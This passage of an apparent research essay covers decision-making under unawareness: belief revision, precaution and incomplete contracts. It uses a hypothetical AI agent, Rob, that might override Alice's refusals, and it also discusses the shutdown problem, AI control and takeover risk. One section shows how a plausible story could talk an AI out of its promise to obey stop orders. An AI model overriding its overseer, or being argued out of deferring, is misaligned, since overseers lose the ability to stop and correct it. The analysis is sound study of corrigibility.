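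They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks how often it would have obeyed based on its own interpretation of the orders. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, a test period of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing.

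A test this short would be less reliable for Rob. If one site in ten uses a club, there is a 35% chance that none of the first ten requests involves a club. If only one site in a hundred uses one, the chance is 90%. Rob could pass the test and then begin to override Alice just as the club became relevant.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that constantly checks for missing features. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's list of things she might care about doesn't include distance from the table. The robot estimates how well each possibility on its list explains the push, and if none explains it well, it lowers its confidence in all of them. Bobu and colleagues admit that the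 robot can still mistake a missing possibility for a slightly clumsy push, especially if its list is varied enough to explain almost anything.

The robot must also decide what to do when its confidence is low. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, the robot learns less from corrections that it can't explain, which keeps it from drawing the wrong lesson. This is sensible for a robot arm because the person's push has already moved it. But if Rob learned less from a refusal it couldn't explain and then acted on its own estimate, it would book the hotel. Rob should obey the refusal but conclude little from it about Alice's taste.

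Rob can have a reason to do this without knowing about travel clubs. Suppose it thinks that a fraction c of the unexplained refusals have a good reason that it hasn't thought of, and guesses that in those cases the booking would be worth −300. Booking outright then seems to be worth

40 − 0.1 × c × 340

This falls below 36.45 when c is more than about 10%, so Rob goes back to asking even if it thinks most unexplained refusals are mistakes. With a milder guess of −100, c would have to be more than about 25%. Halpern and Piermont's placeholders could represent this kind of suspicion.

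Alice could also explain her refusal, although the original game does not allow this. Once Rob knows about travel clubs and how common they are, it can work out that booking outright is worth only 6, and it has a strong incentive to ask.

### Only Rob has thought of it

Finally, suppose Rob knows that one site in ten uses a travel club but can't tell which, and Alice has never thought of travel clubs. We return to the original range of −40 to 60.

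If Rob asks without mentioning the club, Alice answers as she did when neither of them had thought of it, and asking is worth −1.8. This is still better than acting but worse than doing nothing, and Rob can now see that. If it has no way of telling Alice about the club, it should switch itself off and get 0.

If it can tell her, she takes the club into account. A hotel worth u to her is now worth 0.9u − 30 on average, so she approves only if u is more than 33⅓. The chance of this is about 27%, and hotels above that level are worth 46⅔ to her on average. Telling her and then asking is therefore worth

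0.267 × (0.9 × 46.7 − 30) ≈ 3.2

Both parts of the theorem hold again, because asking is better than both booking outright and doing nothing. This resembles the result of Garber and colleagues that a machine can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed. But in their model the human learns from the machine's messages which of several known possibilities is true, whereas Rob has to give Alice a new possibility to consider.

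If Rob could also find out whether a site used a club and tell Alice, she would avoid the clubs completely, and asking would be worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. In Quiggin's terms, the value of awareness is 5, the gain from −1.8 to 3.2, and the value of information is a further 13. So an honest warning is useful even if Rob can't make it specific, but in this example most of the gain comes from checking the site.

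The warning also raises the share of bookings Alice refuses from 40% to 73%. One definition of a well-behaved machine might not allow such a warning. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley requires that a machine neither try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button nor try to cause them to press it. If we treat a refusal as pressing the button, a strict reading of this rule could forbid Rob from warning Alice in the hope that she will refuse. The paper drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because it may be good for a machine to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

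Rob is willing to warn Alice because they have the same payoff. An agent with its own aims might prefer to say nothing, as a later section explains.

The warning also changes how much Alice values the later stop. If she knows about the club and can use the stop to limit the loss to 50, she approves any hotel worth more than about 5.6 to her, and asking is worth about 13.3. The stop is then worth about 10 to her, so she would no longer give it up for a discount of 1. But if she already has the stop, the warning raises the value of asking only from 13.2 to 13.3. A reliable stop can therefore make up for most of what Alice hasn't thought of, but she may need the warning to see why she should keep it.

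## Revising beliefs, and planning, when new possibilities can appear

Rob's warning that one booking site in ten uses a travel club gave Alice both a new possibility and a probability for it. People usually get only the possibility and have to work out the probability themselves. They can't do this by conditionalising, because that requires a prior probability for the new possibility, which they don't have.

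### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known rule for revising beliefs when someone thinks of a new possibility. The probabilities of the possibilities she had already thought of should shrink to make room for the new one, but keep the same ratios to one another. This is the reverse of conditionalising, which removes possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

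Suppose the overseer of a payment system thinks there is a 60% chance that the next failure will be a software bug, a 30% chance that it will be a hardware fault and a 10% chance that it will be an operator error. A colleague mentions expired security certificates, which had never occurred to her, and she decides to give them 20%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other three drop to 48%, 24% and 8%, so a bug is still twice as likely as a hardware fault. But the rule doesn't determine whether certificates should get 20% or 2%.

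A record of past failures could supply that figure. Schipper shows that the rule for predicting new species, which the overseer could apply to new kinds of failure, also preserves the ratios. Suppose α = 0, θ = 1, and she has seen 66 bugs and 33 hardware faults. She gives a 66% chance that the next failure is a bug, 33% that it is a hardware fault and 1% that it is something new. If it is an expired certificate, her probabilities for the failure after that are 66/101 for a bug, 33/101 for a hardware fault, 1/101 for another certificate and 1/101 for something else new. She still considers a bug twice as likely as a hardware fault, as she should, because one expired certificate is no evidence about which of the two is more common.

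### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Often a new possibility does affect how the old ones compare. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) imagines that you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

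Say you give the other tenant 20%. If you keep the ratio between Bob and the landlord, they get 40% each. But you also gave "the singer is a tenant" 50%, the same as the landlord, because Bob was the only tenant you had in mind. "The singer is a tenant" now gets 60% and the landlord 40%. If you instead keep the ratio between "the singer is a tenant" and the landlord, the landlord stays at 50% and Bob falls to 30%, so you can't keep both ratios. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction on the rule gives the right results, and that we have to look at the attitudes people were already disposed to have towards things they hadn't thought of.

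Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that awareness grows in two stages. People first revise the list of possibilities and then extend their beliefs to the new list. A rule about ratios applies at the second stage. In Mahtani's flat example, you would have to settle how "tenant" and "Bob" fit together on the new list before deciding which ratios to keep.

An example from Steele and Stefánsson is harder to handle in this way. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. "Affair" and "good friends" still mean the same things, but an affair now seems less likely relative to friendship, because good friends planning a party would also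 have a reason to lie.

Rob's records contain a similar case. The confident Rob of the previous section saw Alice refuse 19% of bookings, and attributed 10 of those percentage points to her dislike of the hotel and 9 to error. If Rob then hears about travel clubs and keeps the ratio of 10 to 9, it will take probability from both explanations. But the clubs are an alternative only to error, because Rob had expected the 10 points before it saw any refusals. Rob could still use reverse Bayesianism by going back to the probabilities it had before it looked at the records, adding the clubs there with the ratios intact, and then conditionalising on everything it has seen since. This gives a sensible answer, but Rob has to remember which evidence each belief came from.

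Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, works out more exactly when the ratios should stay the same. Suppose a patient thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 or C with probability 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient had no probability for C2, so he first has to split C's probability between the variants. If he gives each 1/8, he can then drop C2 and scale up the rest, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. With a different split, A could end up anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3, but it is always twice as likely as B because the news doesn't rule out any part of either.

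Suppose instead the doctor had said that the laboratory has two machines, one of them unreliable, and that the patient's sample went through the unreliable one. He could have any of the three diseases whichever machine was used. In such cases Piermont's rule permits almost any new probabilities, as long as whatever was impossible before stays impossible. Pettigrew reaches a related conclusion by applying the standard arguments for conditionalising to growing awareness. Those arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support several different rules for growing awareness.

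### Hearing of a possibility as evidence

Halpern and Piermont use placeholders to stand for whatever a person can't name, and they treat the discovery of a new proposition as evidence. When someone becomes aware of a new proposition, she drops the states in which she had nothing left to discover. In the remaining states, she replaces a placeholder with the new proposition, then scales up the probabilities.

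For example, suppose Rob thinks there is a 90% chance that it has thought of everything, in which case all of Alice's unexplained refusals are mistakes. It thinks there is a 10% chance that she knows something it doesn't, in which case 80% of them are justified. Rob therefore thinks an unexplained refusal has an 8% chance of being justified. If Rob guesses that a justified refusal saves Alice from a loss of 300, that chance is just below the 10% or so at which it would go back to asking her.

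Rob then reads that some booking sites enrol their guests in travel clubs. It doesn't learn how common these clubs are or whether Alice has heard of them. But it now knows it hadn't thought of everything, and if it takes the clubs to be what it had missed, the chance that an unexplained refusal is justified rises from 8% to 80%. Rob now estimates that booking outright is worth about 13 and asking first is worth 36, so it starts asking again. Under reverse Bayesianism, the ratio of justified refusals to mistakes would have stayed at 8 to 92.

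The rule has limits. If Rob had been certain that it had thought of everything, Halpern and Piermont would place no constraint on its new beliefs. If it had several placeholders, it might not know which one the clubs should replace, and could end up more uncertain than before. Rob also has to guess both the 10% and the 80% in advance.

A person who hears of a possibility for the first time may misread the details that come with it. Halpern and Piermont give the example of restaurants that can choose whether to display a hygiene grade from A to F. A customer who knows the scale will be suspicious of a restaurant that displays nothing, but a customer who has never heard of it may think that the only grades are pass and fail, so a restaurant with a respectable B may prefer not to display it. An AI system that rates a danger "moderate" could similarly mislead an overseer who is hearing of the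 danger for the first time and doesn't know the other ratings on the scale.

### Putting numbers on the unknown

In the cases so far, the new possibility has already appeared. Someone who expects to have missed something may also want to allow for it before she acts. The simplest way is to add a catch-all column to her table, headed "something else".

The conservationist valued releasing the moth at 2.8 and uprooting the prickly pear by hand at 0. Suppose she gives "something else" a probability of 10% and thinks it matters only if she releases the moth. The rest of her table now contributes 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52. If she values the unknown outcome at −20, releasing the moth is worth 0.52 and she should do it. If she values it at −30, releasing the moth is worth −0.48 and she shouldn't. She could defend the 10% by pointing to how often imported species have caused new kinds of trouble. She would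 find it much harder to explain why an outcome she can't describe should be worth −20 and not −30.

A catch-all does make later revision easier. If native plants occur to her, she can take their probability out of "something else" and leave the other columns alone. Many philosophers consider catch-alls defective and conclude that orthodox Bayesianism can't handle growing awareness. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this doesn't follow, because becoming aware of something means getting better at telling possibilities apart, which the orthodox theory describes well.

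Karni and Vierø (2014) show how to infer from a person's choices both how likely she thinks she is to discover something unimaginable and what she thinks that discovery would be worth. If she would release the moth for a grant of one size but not for a smaller one, an observer can work out the value she puts on the unknown. The method is useful for describing her, but she can't use it to decide, because she would have to know what to choose before she could work out that value.

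The placeholder value proposed by Halpern and colleagues has the same weakness. Their full formula covers a series of choices:

Val\*(a) = ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × E[u(a) + δ × (the best Val\* available next time)]

As before, ξ is her guess at the chance of a surprise and v\* is her guess at its value, but v\* now covers her whole future after the surprise. The immediate utility of action a is u(a), and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the future. E is the average over all the models of the world she has in mind.

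The example of the colonial governor shows how much depends on ξ. He expected −1 with his bounty on cobras and −2 without it. Consider a single year, and suppose he had correctly guessed that a surprise would be worth −5 and thought it 10% likely. The bounty would still have seemed worth 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.4, so he would still have paid it. He would have changed his mind only if he had thought the probability of a surprise was more than 25%.

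He could have looked up how often earlier bounties had gone wrong, but such a record covers only what people have tried. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The tribe has never missed a day, so nothing has ever surprised it. Similarly, if an overseer has never let an AI agent run a certain command, the lack of recorded surprises from that command is no reason to set ξ low.

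A generous v\* would also encourage experiments at awkward moments, because a machine with a fixed v\* would experiment most when its known prospects were poor. Suppose an experiment has a 20% chance of leading to a surprise, and otherwise wastes one period before the machine returns to the familiar option. If the familiar option is worth 10 in total and the wasted period loses 1, the experiment is worthwhile only if v\* is above 14. If the familiar option is worth 5 and the wasted period loses 0.5, v\* only has to be above 7.

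### Precaution

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, try to avoid relying on the numbers that are hardest to find. Someone who keeps discovering things she had missed has examples of times when she was unaware of something, but none of a time when she was aware of everything. By induction, she is probably missing something now. Grant and Quiggin accept that this reasoning doesn't give her a precise probability, so they use it to justify a rule of conduct.

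Their strict rule applies when she has a secure option, meaning one that isn't open to surprises. It requires her to reject any plan that experience suggests could bring bad surprises. If it applied without a secure option, it could forbid everything, which is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Even when she has a secure option, the rule forbids her to pay for a study of a project's risks, because the study might uncover a hazard and she would have to abandon the project after paying for the study. Grant and Quiggin therefore propose a modified rule, which allows a plan if it includes a fallback that keeps the possible loss smaller than the expected gain.

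In an illustrative example, a project brings a benefit of 10 and has a 20% chance of causing damage, which the decision-maker estimates at 10. In three cases out of ten, a hazard she hasn't thought of would make the damage 200 instead. A study costs 1 and reveals the hazard if there is one.

| What she does | What she expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −3.4 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
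| Study, then approve unless a new hazard turns up | 7 | 4.6 |

By her own figures, the study wastes 1, for the same reason that Alice and Rob saw no value in a later stop. She commissions it only because she follows the modified rule. To apply it, she needs the 7 she expects to gain and the 1 she stands to lose. Her existing model contains both, so she doesn't have to guess how bad the hazard is. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified rule does better than the strict one whenever a bad surprise is less likely than not. The fallback keeps the loss smaller than the gain, so if the gain is also more likely, it must outweigh the loss. With these figures, the study would be worthwhile even if the chance of a surprise were 87%.

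This is a good answer to the problem of missing numbers, but if the study finds the hazard less than about half the time, she does better to reject the project. The rule also assumes that surprises are mostly bad. In the hotel example, an unforeseen benefit of 300 made caution the worse choice. An AI system may also have no secure option once it is partway through a task, since stopping can do damage. Before the destroy command, though, Grigorev had a secure option, which was to leave the duplicates alone, and an easy study, which was to read a Terraform plan first.

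Grant and Quiggin also consider a case where a developer proposes the project and a regulator decides whether to approve it. The developer receives the benefit and pays for any study, while the public bears the damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the developer has no reason to look for hazards, because a study can only give the regulator grounds to refuse. If the regulator instead rejects any project submitted without a study, the developer will usually pay for one. An overseer could similarly refuse any destructive command that an AI agent proposes without a list of what the command will delete.

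### Whether the options can be compared at all

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that some guesses about the unknown are too imprecise to support any decision. His method is to calculate each option's expected value under every assignment of probabilities and values that the evidence allows, including those for a catch-all that covers possibilities we haven't thought of. One option is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every assignment. If neither option is better and they aren't equal under every assignment, we can't compare them.

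He applies this to research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. The research might reduce the chance that such systems take over the future, but it might also make AI companies complacent. He estimates that its effect on that chance is somewhere between a fall of two percentage points and a rise of one. He says that he made these numbers up, and that a narrower range would be even more arbitrary. The possibilities we already know about are a poor guide to the rest, because we didn't find them by random sampling. Everyone notices what interests them, and people who like to act may notice more reasons for acting.

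This is a serious objection to putting a single number on "something else", but wide ranges can still settle some choices. Suppose Alice can stop a booking after approving it, and never stops a good one by mistake. She can say only that the chance of a surprise is between 0.5% and 10%, and that stopping would then save her between 50 and 250. She approves 60% of bookings, so the right to stop is worth between 0.6 × 0.005 × 50 = 0.15 and 0.6 × 0.1 × 250 = 15. If the site offers her a discount to give up that right, she should refuse a discount of 0.1 and accept one of 20. DiGiovanni's test doesn't settle whether she should accept a discount of 1.

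The argument may also count against ordinary decisions that are reasonable. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with eating a sandwich, for example. DiGiovanni replies that we understand everyday choices well enough for the remaining imprecision not to matter, and that his target is people who try to do what is best for everyone over the whole future. But this looks like a difference of degree. An overseer approving a routine deletion can draw on thousands of similar cases, so her decision is close to an everyday one. An overseer approving the first system of its kind has much less evidence, and her estimates may well be too imprecise to rank her options. Even then, some cautious choices might not depend on arbitrary guesses. *Cluelessness* raises this possibility for saving resources until the situation is clearer.

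### Promises made before a possibility appeared

If a person reconsiders her plan whenever she thinks of something new, other people have a reason to bring new possibilities to her attention. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this problem for agents that commit early. An updateless agent picks the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even if it later learns something that makes a different action look better. Such agents have an advantage over opponents who can predict them, which might push AI systems to commit before they have thought of everything relevant.

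Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One driver's opponent moves first, but he can predict her plan perfectly. She gets 0 if he swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves and he doesn't, and −10 if they crash. If she plans never to swerve, he will foresee this and swerve, so she expects to get 0.

The driver hasn't considered that her opponent might be reckless and drive straight whatever she does. The idea occurs to her only when she sees him fail to swerve. If she is open-minded, she then asks what probability she should have given to a reckless opponent at the start, and which plan would have been best given that probability. Say the probability is 20%.

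| Her plan | Ordinary opponent (80%) | Reckless opponent (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swerve | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve if he doesn't | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Given her new beliefs, she should have planned to swerve, and she would swerve whenever she put the probability of a reckless opponent above 10%. But an ordinary opponent can predict this too. He drives straight on to make her consider that he might be reckless, and she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. She could prevent this by refusing to reconsider her plan, but then she would crash into every opponent who really was reckless.

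This game proves that no general method can guarantee both that she follows the plan she currently judges best and that she can't be exploited in this way. These goals conflict when an adversary can make someone aware of a fact that changes her mind in his favour, and changing her mind hurts her in those cases but is still best on average over all cases. Macé and colleagues prefer the plan that is best on average, and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. They allow that an agent might do better to stop reconsidering altogether, for example if other people find a fixed plan easier to predict and respond to it more favourably.

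An AI system that has promised to defer could face the same conflict. Suppose it has promised to obey every order to stop, and someone then suggests that a thief may have taken over the overseer's account. If the system refuses to reconsider its promise, a thief who does control the account can stop it whenever he likes. If it is willing to reconsider, anyone who wants it to ignore the real overseer can try to talk it out of its promise with a plausible story about a thief.

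How easily they succeed depends on what the system has promised. Suppose it has promised to stop when told to, and that a needless stop does 10 units of harm while ignoring a genuine order to stop does 100. If the system reconsiders its promise, it should break it only if it thinks the order is more than about 91% likely to come from the thief, since 100 / 110 is about 0.91. Now suppose it has promised to carry out every instruction, and that obeying the thief does 100 units of harm while ignoring the overseer does 10. It should then break its promise once the thief is more than about 9% likely. So a system that is open to new possibilities can still make a fairly dependable promise to stop, as long as stopping is safe, but a promise to carry out every instruction would be less dependable.

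These thresholds depend on the system's own estimates, which may be wrong. A later section considers rules that the system would follow without recalculating. Unlike the driver, an AI system can also tell its overseer about the new possibility and ask again. If the suspicion concerns her account, it can stop and try to reach her another way.

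## Incomplete contracts and the right to decide what they leave out

People can only make promises about things they have thought of, and being willing to reopen a promise can invite exploitation, as the game of Chicken showed. The parties to a contract can instead leave a gap in it and agree in advance who will decide what to do in cases the contract doesn't cover.

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, traces this idea to the summer of 1983, when he and Sanford Grossman were trying to explain why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Economic theory at the time dealt with complete contracts, which specify what will happen in every circumstance, even if one party can conceal its effort or its costs. Real contracts are vague and leave out important things, as lawyers had long known. Grossman and Hart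 asked who holds the residual control right, which is the right to decide what a contract leaves out. They concluded that to own something is to hold this right over it, so an owner may use her property in any way that she has not signed away.

### The power plant and the coal mine

In Hart's main example, a power plant opens next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and it is hard to say in advance what "pure" should mean. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The plant can ask to renegotiate, but bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive, so the mine can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal, a problem economists call hold-up.

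The mine has this power because its owner decides what kind of coal to dig. If the plant had bought the mine, it could order cleaner coal and replace the manager if she refused. But she would then have less reason to look for better ways of running the mine, because she would need the plant's permission to use them and the plant could demand a share of the gain.

In this theory, the fear of hold-up causes the damage. Once ash matters, both sides can see what the contract left out, and they bargain until the mine produces the better coal, whoever owns the mine. But a plant owner who expects to lose much of the profit in that bargaining may guard against it from the start, for example by building the plant halfway between several mines.

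An example with invented figures shows how this determines who should have control. Suppose the plant can spend 4 on a boiler designed for this mine's coal, which would add 6 to the two sides' joint earnings. The manager can spend 2 on developing a cheaper way to dig, which would add 3. Whoever controls the mine keeps the whole gain from their own investment. The other party needs the controller's cooperation to benefit from theirs, so the two split the gain from that investment equally.

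| Who controls the mine | Plant's return on the boiler | Manager's return on her idea | Who invests | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | The plant | 2 |
| The manager | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | The manager | 1 |

The plant should have control, because its investment is worth more. If the manager owns the mine at the start, the plant can buy it from her for any price between 1 and 2, and both will be better off. Whichever of them has control, together they gain less than the 3 they would gain if both invested.

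They could reach a total of 3 if the contract could require the boiler. The manager would keep the mine and pay the plant 2 in advance to install the boiler, leaving the plant with 1 and herself with 2. Hart therefore has to assume that some investments can't go into a contract. A court can check where a plant is, but perhaps not how well its boiler suits one mine's coal, or how hard a manager has thought.

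Who should have control depends on whose investment requires it, so control should not always go to the party with the more valuable investment. Suppose the boiler costs 2.5 instead of 4. Without control, the plant still receives half of the boiler's gain, which is 3, so it now installs the boiler anyway. Giving the manager control then adds her idea, for a total of 3.5 + 1 = 4.5, compared with 3.5 if the plant has control.

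Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the same reasoning to private prisons in 1997. American governments sign elaborate contracts with prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care and education. The contracts are much less complete about the guards' use of force and the quality of staff, so a company can meet all the terms and still save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards. A government that runs its own prison can forbid this, but its warden has less incentive to find good ways to save money or rehabilitate prisoners. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that the case for private companies is weak for maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence matters most, and may be stronger for halfway houses. Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent.

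### People nobody can replace

Buying the mine helps the plant only if it can replace the manager. Suppose nobody else can run the mine, so the boiler is useless without her. Even as an employee, she can demand half of the 6 that the boiler adds. The plant would spend 4 to get only 3, so it won't install the boiler even if it owns the mine. The manager's own idea is still worth pursuing only if she has control. The total gain is therefore 0 if the plant owns the mine and 1 if she does.

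This is an instance of a general result in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990), that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. This holds even though she already has a strong bargaining position, because giving control to anyone else would not improve their incentives when they would still have to share their gains with her. The paper also finds that assets which depend on each other should have a single owner, since separate owners could each withhold their asset to demand a larger share of the gains.

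Both results are about incentives to invest, not about whether the owner would use control well. They also depend on the details of the model. In *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach*, Schmitz finds that central conclusions of the theory may be overturned if one party can still shirk after the investments are complete. In *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, Holmström (1998) objects that the model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do.

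### Control that changes hands

In the first example, the plant could afford to buy the mine. Bargaining works less well if one side has no money. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies an entrepreneur with no money and a rich investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about things she can't hand over to him, such as pursuing her own vision or staying in charge.

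Suppose a company needs 80 to start and all its profit will go to the investor. Good and bad years are equally likely. Once the founder and the investor know which kind of year it is, someone has to choose between the founder's plan and the most profitable plan, which in a bad year is to sell the company's assets.

| | Profit | Founder's private benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year, founder's plan | 100 | 30 | 130 |
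| Good year, highest profit | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Bad year, founder's plan | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Bad year, highest profit | 70 | 0 | 70 |

If the founder always decides, the investor has to pay her at least 30 to give up her plan in a bad year. He gets 100 in a good year and at most 40 in a bad one, which averages at most 70, so he won't invest the 80. If the investor always decides, he averages 90 and is willing to invest. But in a good year he destroys a benefit worth 30 to the founder for an extra 10 in profit. She would pay him 10 to stop, but she has no money.

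The best arrangement here is for the founder to decide in good years and the investor in bad ones. The investor then averages 85, which is enough, and they follow the better plan in both kinds of year. Shifting control like this isn't always necessary. If the investor always decided but had promised the founder 11 of the profit in good years, she could offer to give up the 11 if he followed her plan, and he would accept. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that Aghion and Bolton's main result on shifting control needs an additional condition. A later model by Yerramilli (2011) supports a similar arrangement, in which managers keep control only after good performance.

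Venture capital contracts provide some evidence. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 young companies, mostly in the late 1990s. In 18% of the investments, the investors would gain control of the board if the company did badly. Voting control could also change hands in 18% of the investments, and in 25% of those where a company was raising venture capital for the first time. In one contract, the investors would receive three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a set level. In another, they would gain a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Conversely, in 95% of the investments, the investors would automatically give up their special rights if the company sold shares to the public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price they had paid.

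Investors also demanded more control when they had less evidence that a company would succeed. They were almost 30% more likely to have full voting control if the company had no revenue yet, and 20% less likely if its founder had built a successful company before. This fits Aghion and Bolton's model, in which founders who have more trouble raising money must give up more control. Many contracts also made it expensive for founders to leave, which suggests that investors worried about hold-up by people they could not easily replace.

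The sample was not random, because the data came from firms that had a relationship with Kaplan and Stromberg, who think these firms were probably better than average. Most of the contracts also contained no explicit shift of control. In 61% of the investments, neither side had a majority on the board. Kaplan and Stromberg treat this as similar to shifting control because they assume, plausibly, that independent directors are likely to side with the investors if the company does badly.

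The parties to these contracts foresaw an event but not the decisions that would follow it. They could agree on a minimum net worth without knowing what might cause the company to fall below it or what the board should do next.

### Foreseeing payoffs without describing events

The parties in these models know more than the word "unforeseen" suggests. The power plant doesn't know that ash will be the impurity that matters, but it must know how much it is likely to lose in the bargaining to work out that the boiler would return 3 for an outlay of 4. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) points out that the standard models always assume the parties can give a probability to every payoff that each investment might lead to, even if they can't describe the events behind it.

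Such parties are not strictly unaware. They are like a conservationist who has a column headed "something else" and knows exactly how likely it is and what it is worth to her. *Unforeseen Contingencies* shows how this could happen. In its model, the best way for two parties to share a risk depends on so many small features of the situation that no clause they could write would even approximate it, but they can still calculate their expected payoffs.

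Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes a tension between assuming that people are rational enough to foresee their payoffs and assuming that they can't write a better contract. He and Maskin argue that such people don't need to describe events in advance, because they can write a contract about the payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

In a simple case, a seller will supply one item, and nobody can yet say what kind the buyer will need. The right item will be worth 20 to her and any other worth nothing. They can agree that the seller will propose an item when the time comes, and that the buyer will pay 20 if she accepts it and nothing if she refuses. The seller then has a strong incentive to propose the right one. He receives the whole gain, but he can pay her a share of it when they sign.

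### A contract that rewards the truth

Such a contract is harder to write when the values depend on what each side has invested and no court can check them. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives a method for this case, which we can illustrate with the same costs and gains as before. The seller can spend 4 on research that raises the value of his product to the buyer from 14 to 20. The buyer can spend 2 developing a component that lowers the seller's production cost from 8 to 5. Each investment benefits the other side, so neither party would invest without some reward. They can't describe the product or the component yet, but both will later know the value and the cost.

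They sign a contract with four steps:

1. The buyer announces the value and the seller announces the cost.
2. The seller may challenge the buyer's figure.
3. The buyer may challenge the seller's figure in the same way.
4. If nobody makes a challenge, the seller delivers the product at a price equal to the announced value plus the announced cost, minus 12.

If both invest and tell the truth, the price is 20 + 5 − 12 = 13. The seller makes 13 − 5 − 4 = 4 and the buyer makes 20 − 13 − 2 = 5. If the seller skipped his research, he would save 4, but the price would be 6 lower. If the buyer didn't develop her component, she would save 2 but pay 3 more. So both invest, and together they gain 9, the most they can get.

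The weak point is that the buyer would like to understate her value. Suppose she says 14 when the truth is 20. The seller challenges her, and she must immediately pay him a fine of 50. He then offers her the product for 17. Since it is worth 20 to her, she gains 3 by buying it, which shows that she lied, and the seller keeps the 50. If her value really were 14, she would refuse the offer, and he would have to pay a fine of 100 to an outsider. He therefore challenges her only when she lies, so she has no reason to lie. The same procedure keeps the seller honest about his cost.

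Maskin and Tirole extend this to cases where the parties can't list their future options in advance. When the time comes, one party lists every possible action and what it is worth to each side. The other can challenge the list by naming a possible action that is missing or showing that a listed action is impossible. A court only has to check whether an action is possible. Their "irrelevance theorem" states that, under certain conditions, parties who can't describe future events do as well as parties who can. If the theorem applies, the parties don't need to settle who owns the mine to encourage investment.

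One of the conditions is that the contract must not need evidence that has no effect on anyone's payoff. In one of their examples, a worker's product comes out blue if he works and red if he shirks, and nobody cares about the colour. An employer who foresaw this could pay him for a blue product, but one who didn't would have to pay him for quality, which depends partly on luck, and so expose him to risk. Missing a clue can therefore leave people worse off even if they have foreseen all the payoffs, as happened to the investor who had not thought of overseas sales. Maskin and Tirole observe that the standard models of incomplete contracts don't rely on such clues.

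### Why people may not use such contracts

The fine for a failed challenge creates a problem because it has to go to an outsider. Suppose the buyer has lied and the seller has challenged her. She owes him 50, but she can make his challenge fail by refusing to buy. He would then owe the outsider 100, so the two of them would do better to cancel the contract and share that money. If they split it equally, the buyer recovers her 50 and the seller gains nothing from the challenge. Since she can expect this, the threat of a challenge no longer deters her from lying.

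Maskin writes that Ilya Segal and, separately, Hart and Moore showed in 1999 how serious this can be. In their models, the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, they don't mind risk, and the number of possible products is vast. Contracts like the one above then achieve no more than having no contract at all.

Maskin and Tirole reply that people could find ways to prevent renegotiation. They could register the contract publicly, or agree that whoever reveals a secret second contract will collect a large penalty from the other party. Maskin also proposes replacing the fine for a failed challenge with a gamble. A coin toss would decide whether the seller pays the buyer a large sum or receives the same sum from her. If he dislikes risk, this deters him from making false challenges. The buyer gains nothing on average by making a valid challenge fail, and no money goes to an outsider. Hart accepts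 that his side of the argument needs strong assumptions and says he isn't comfortable with them.

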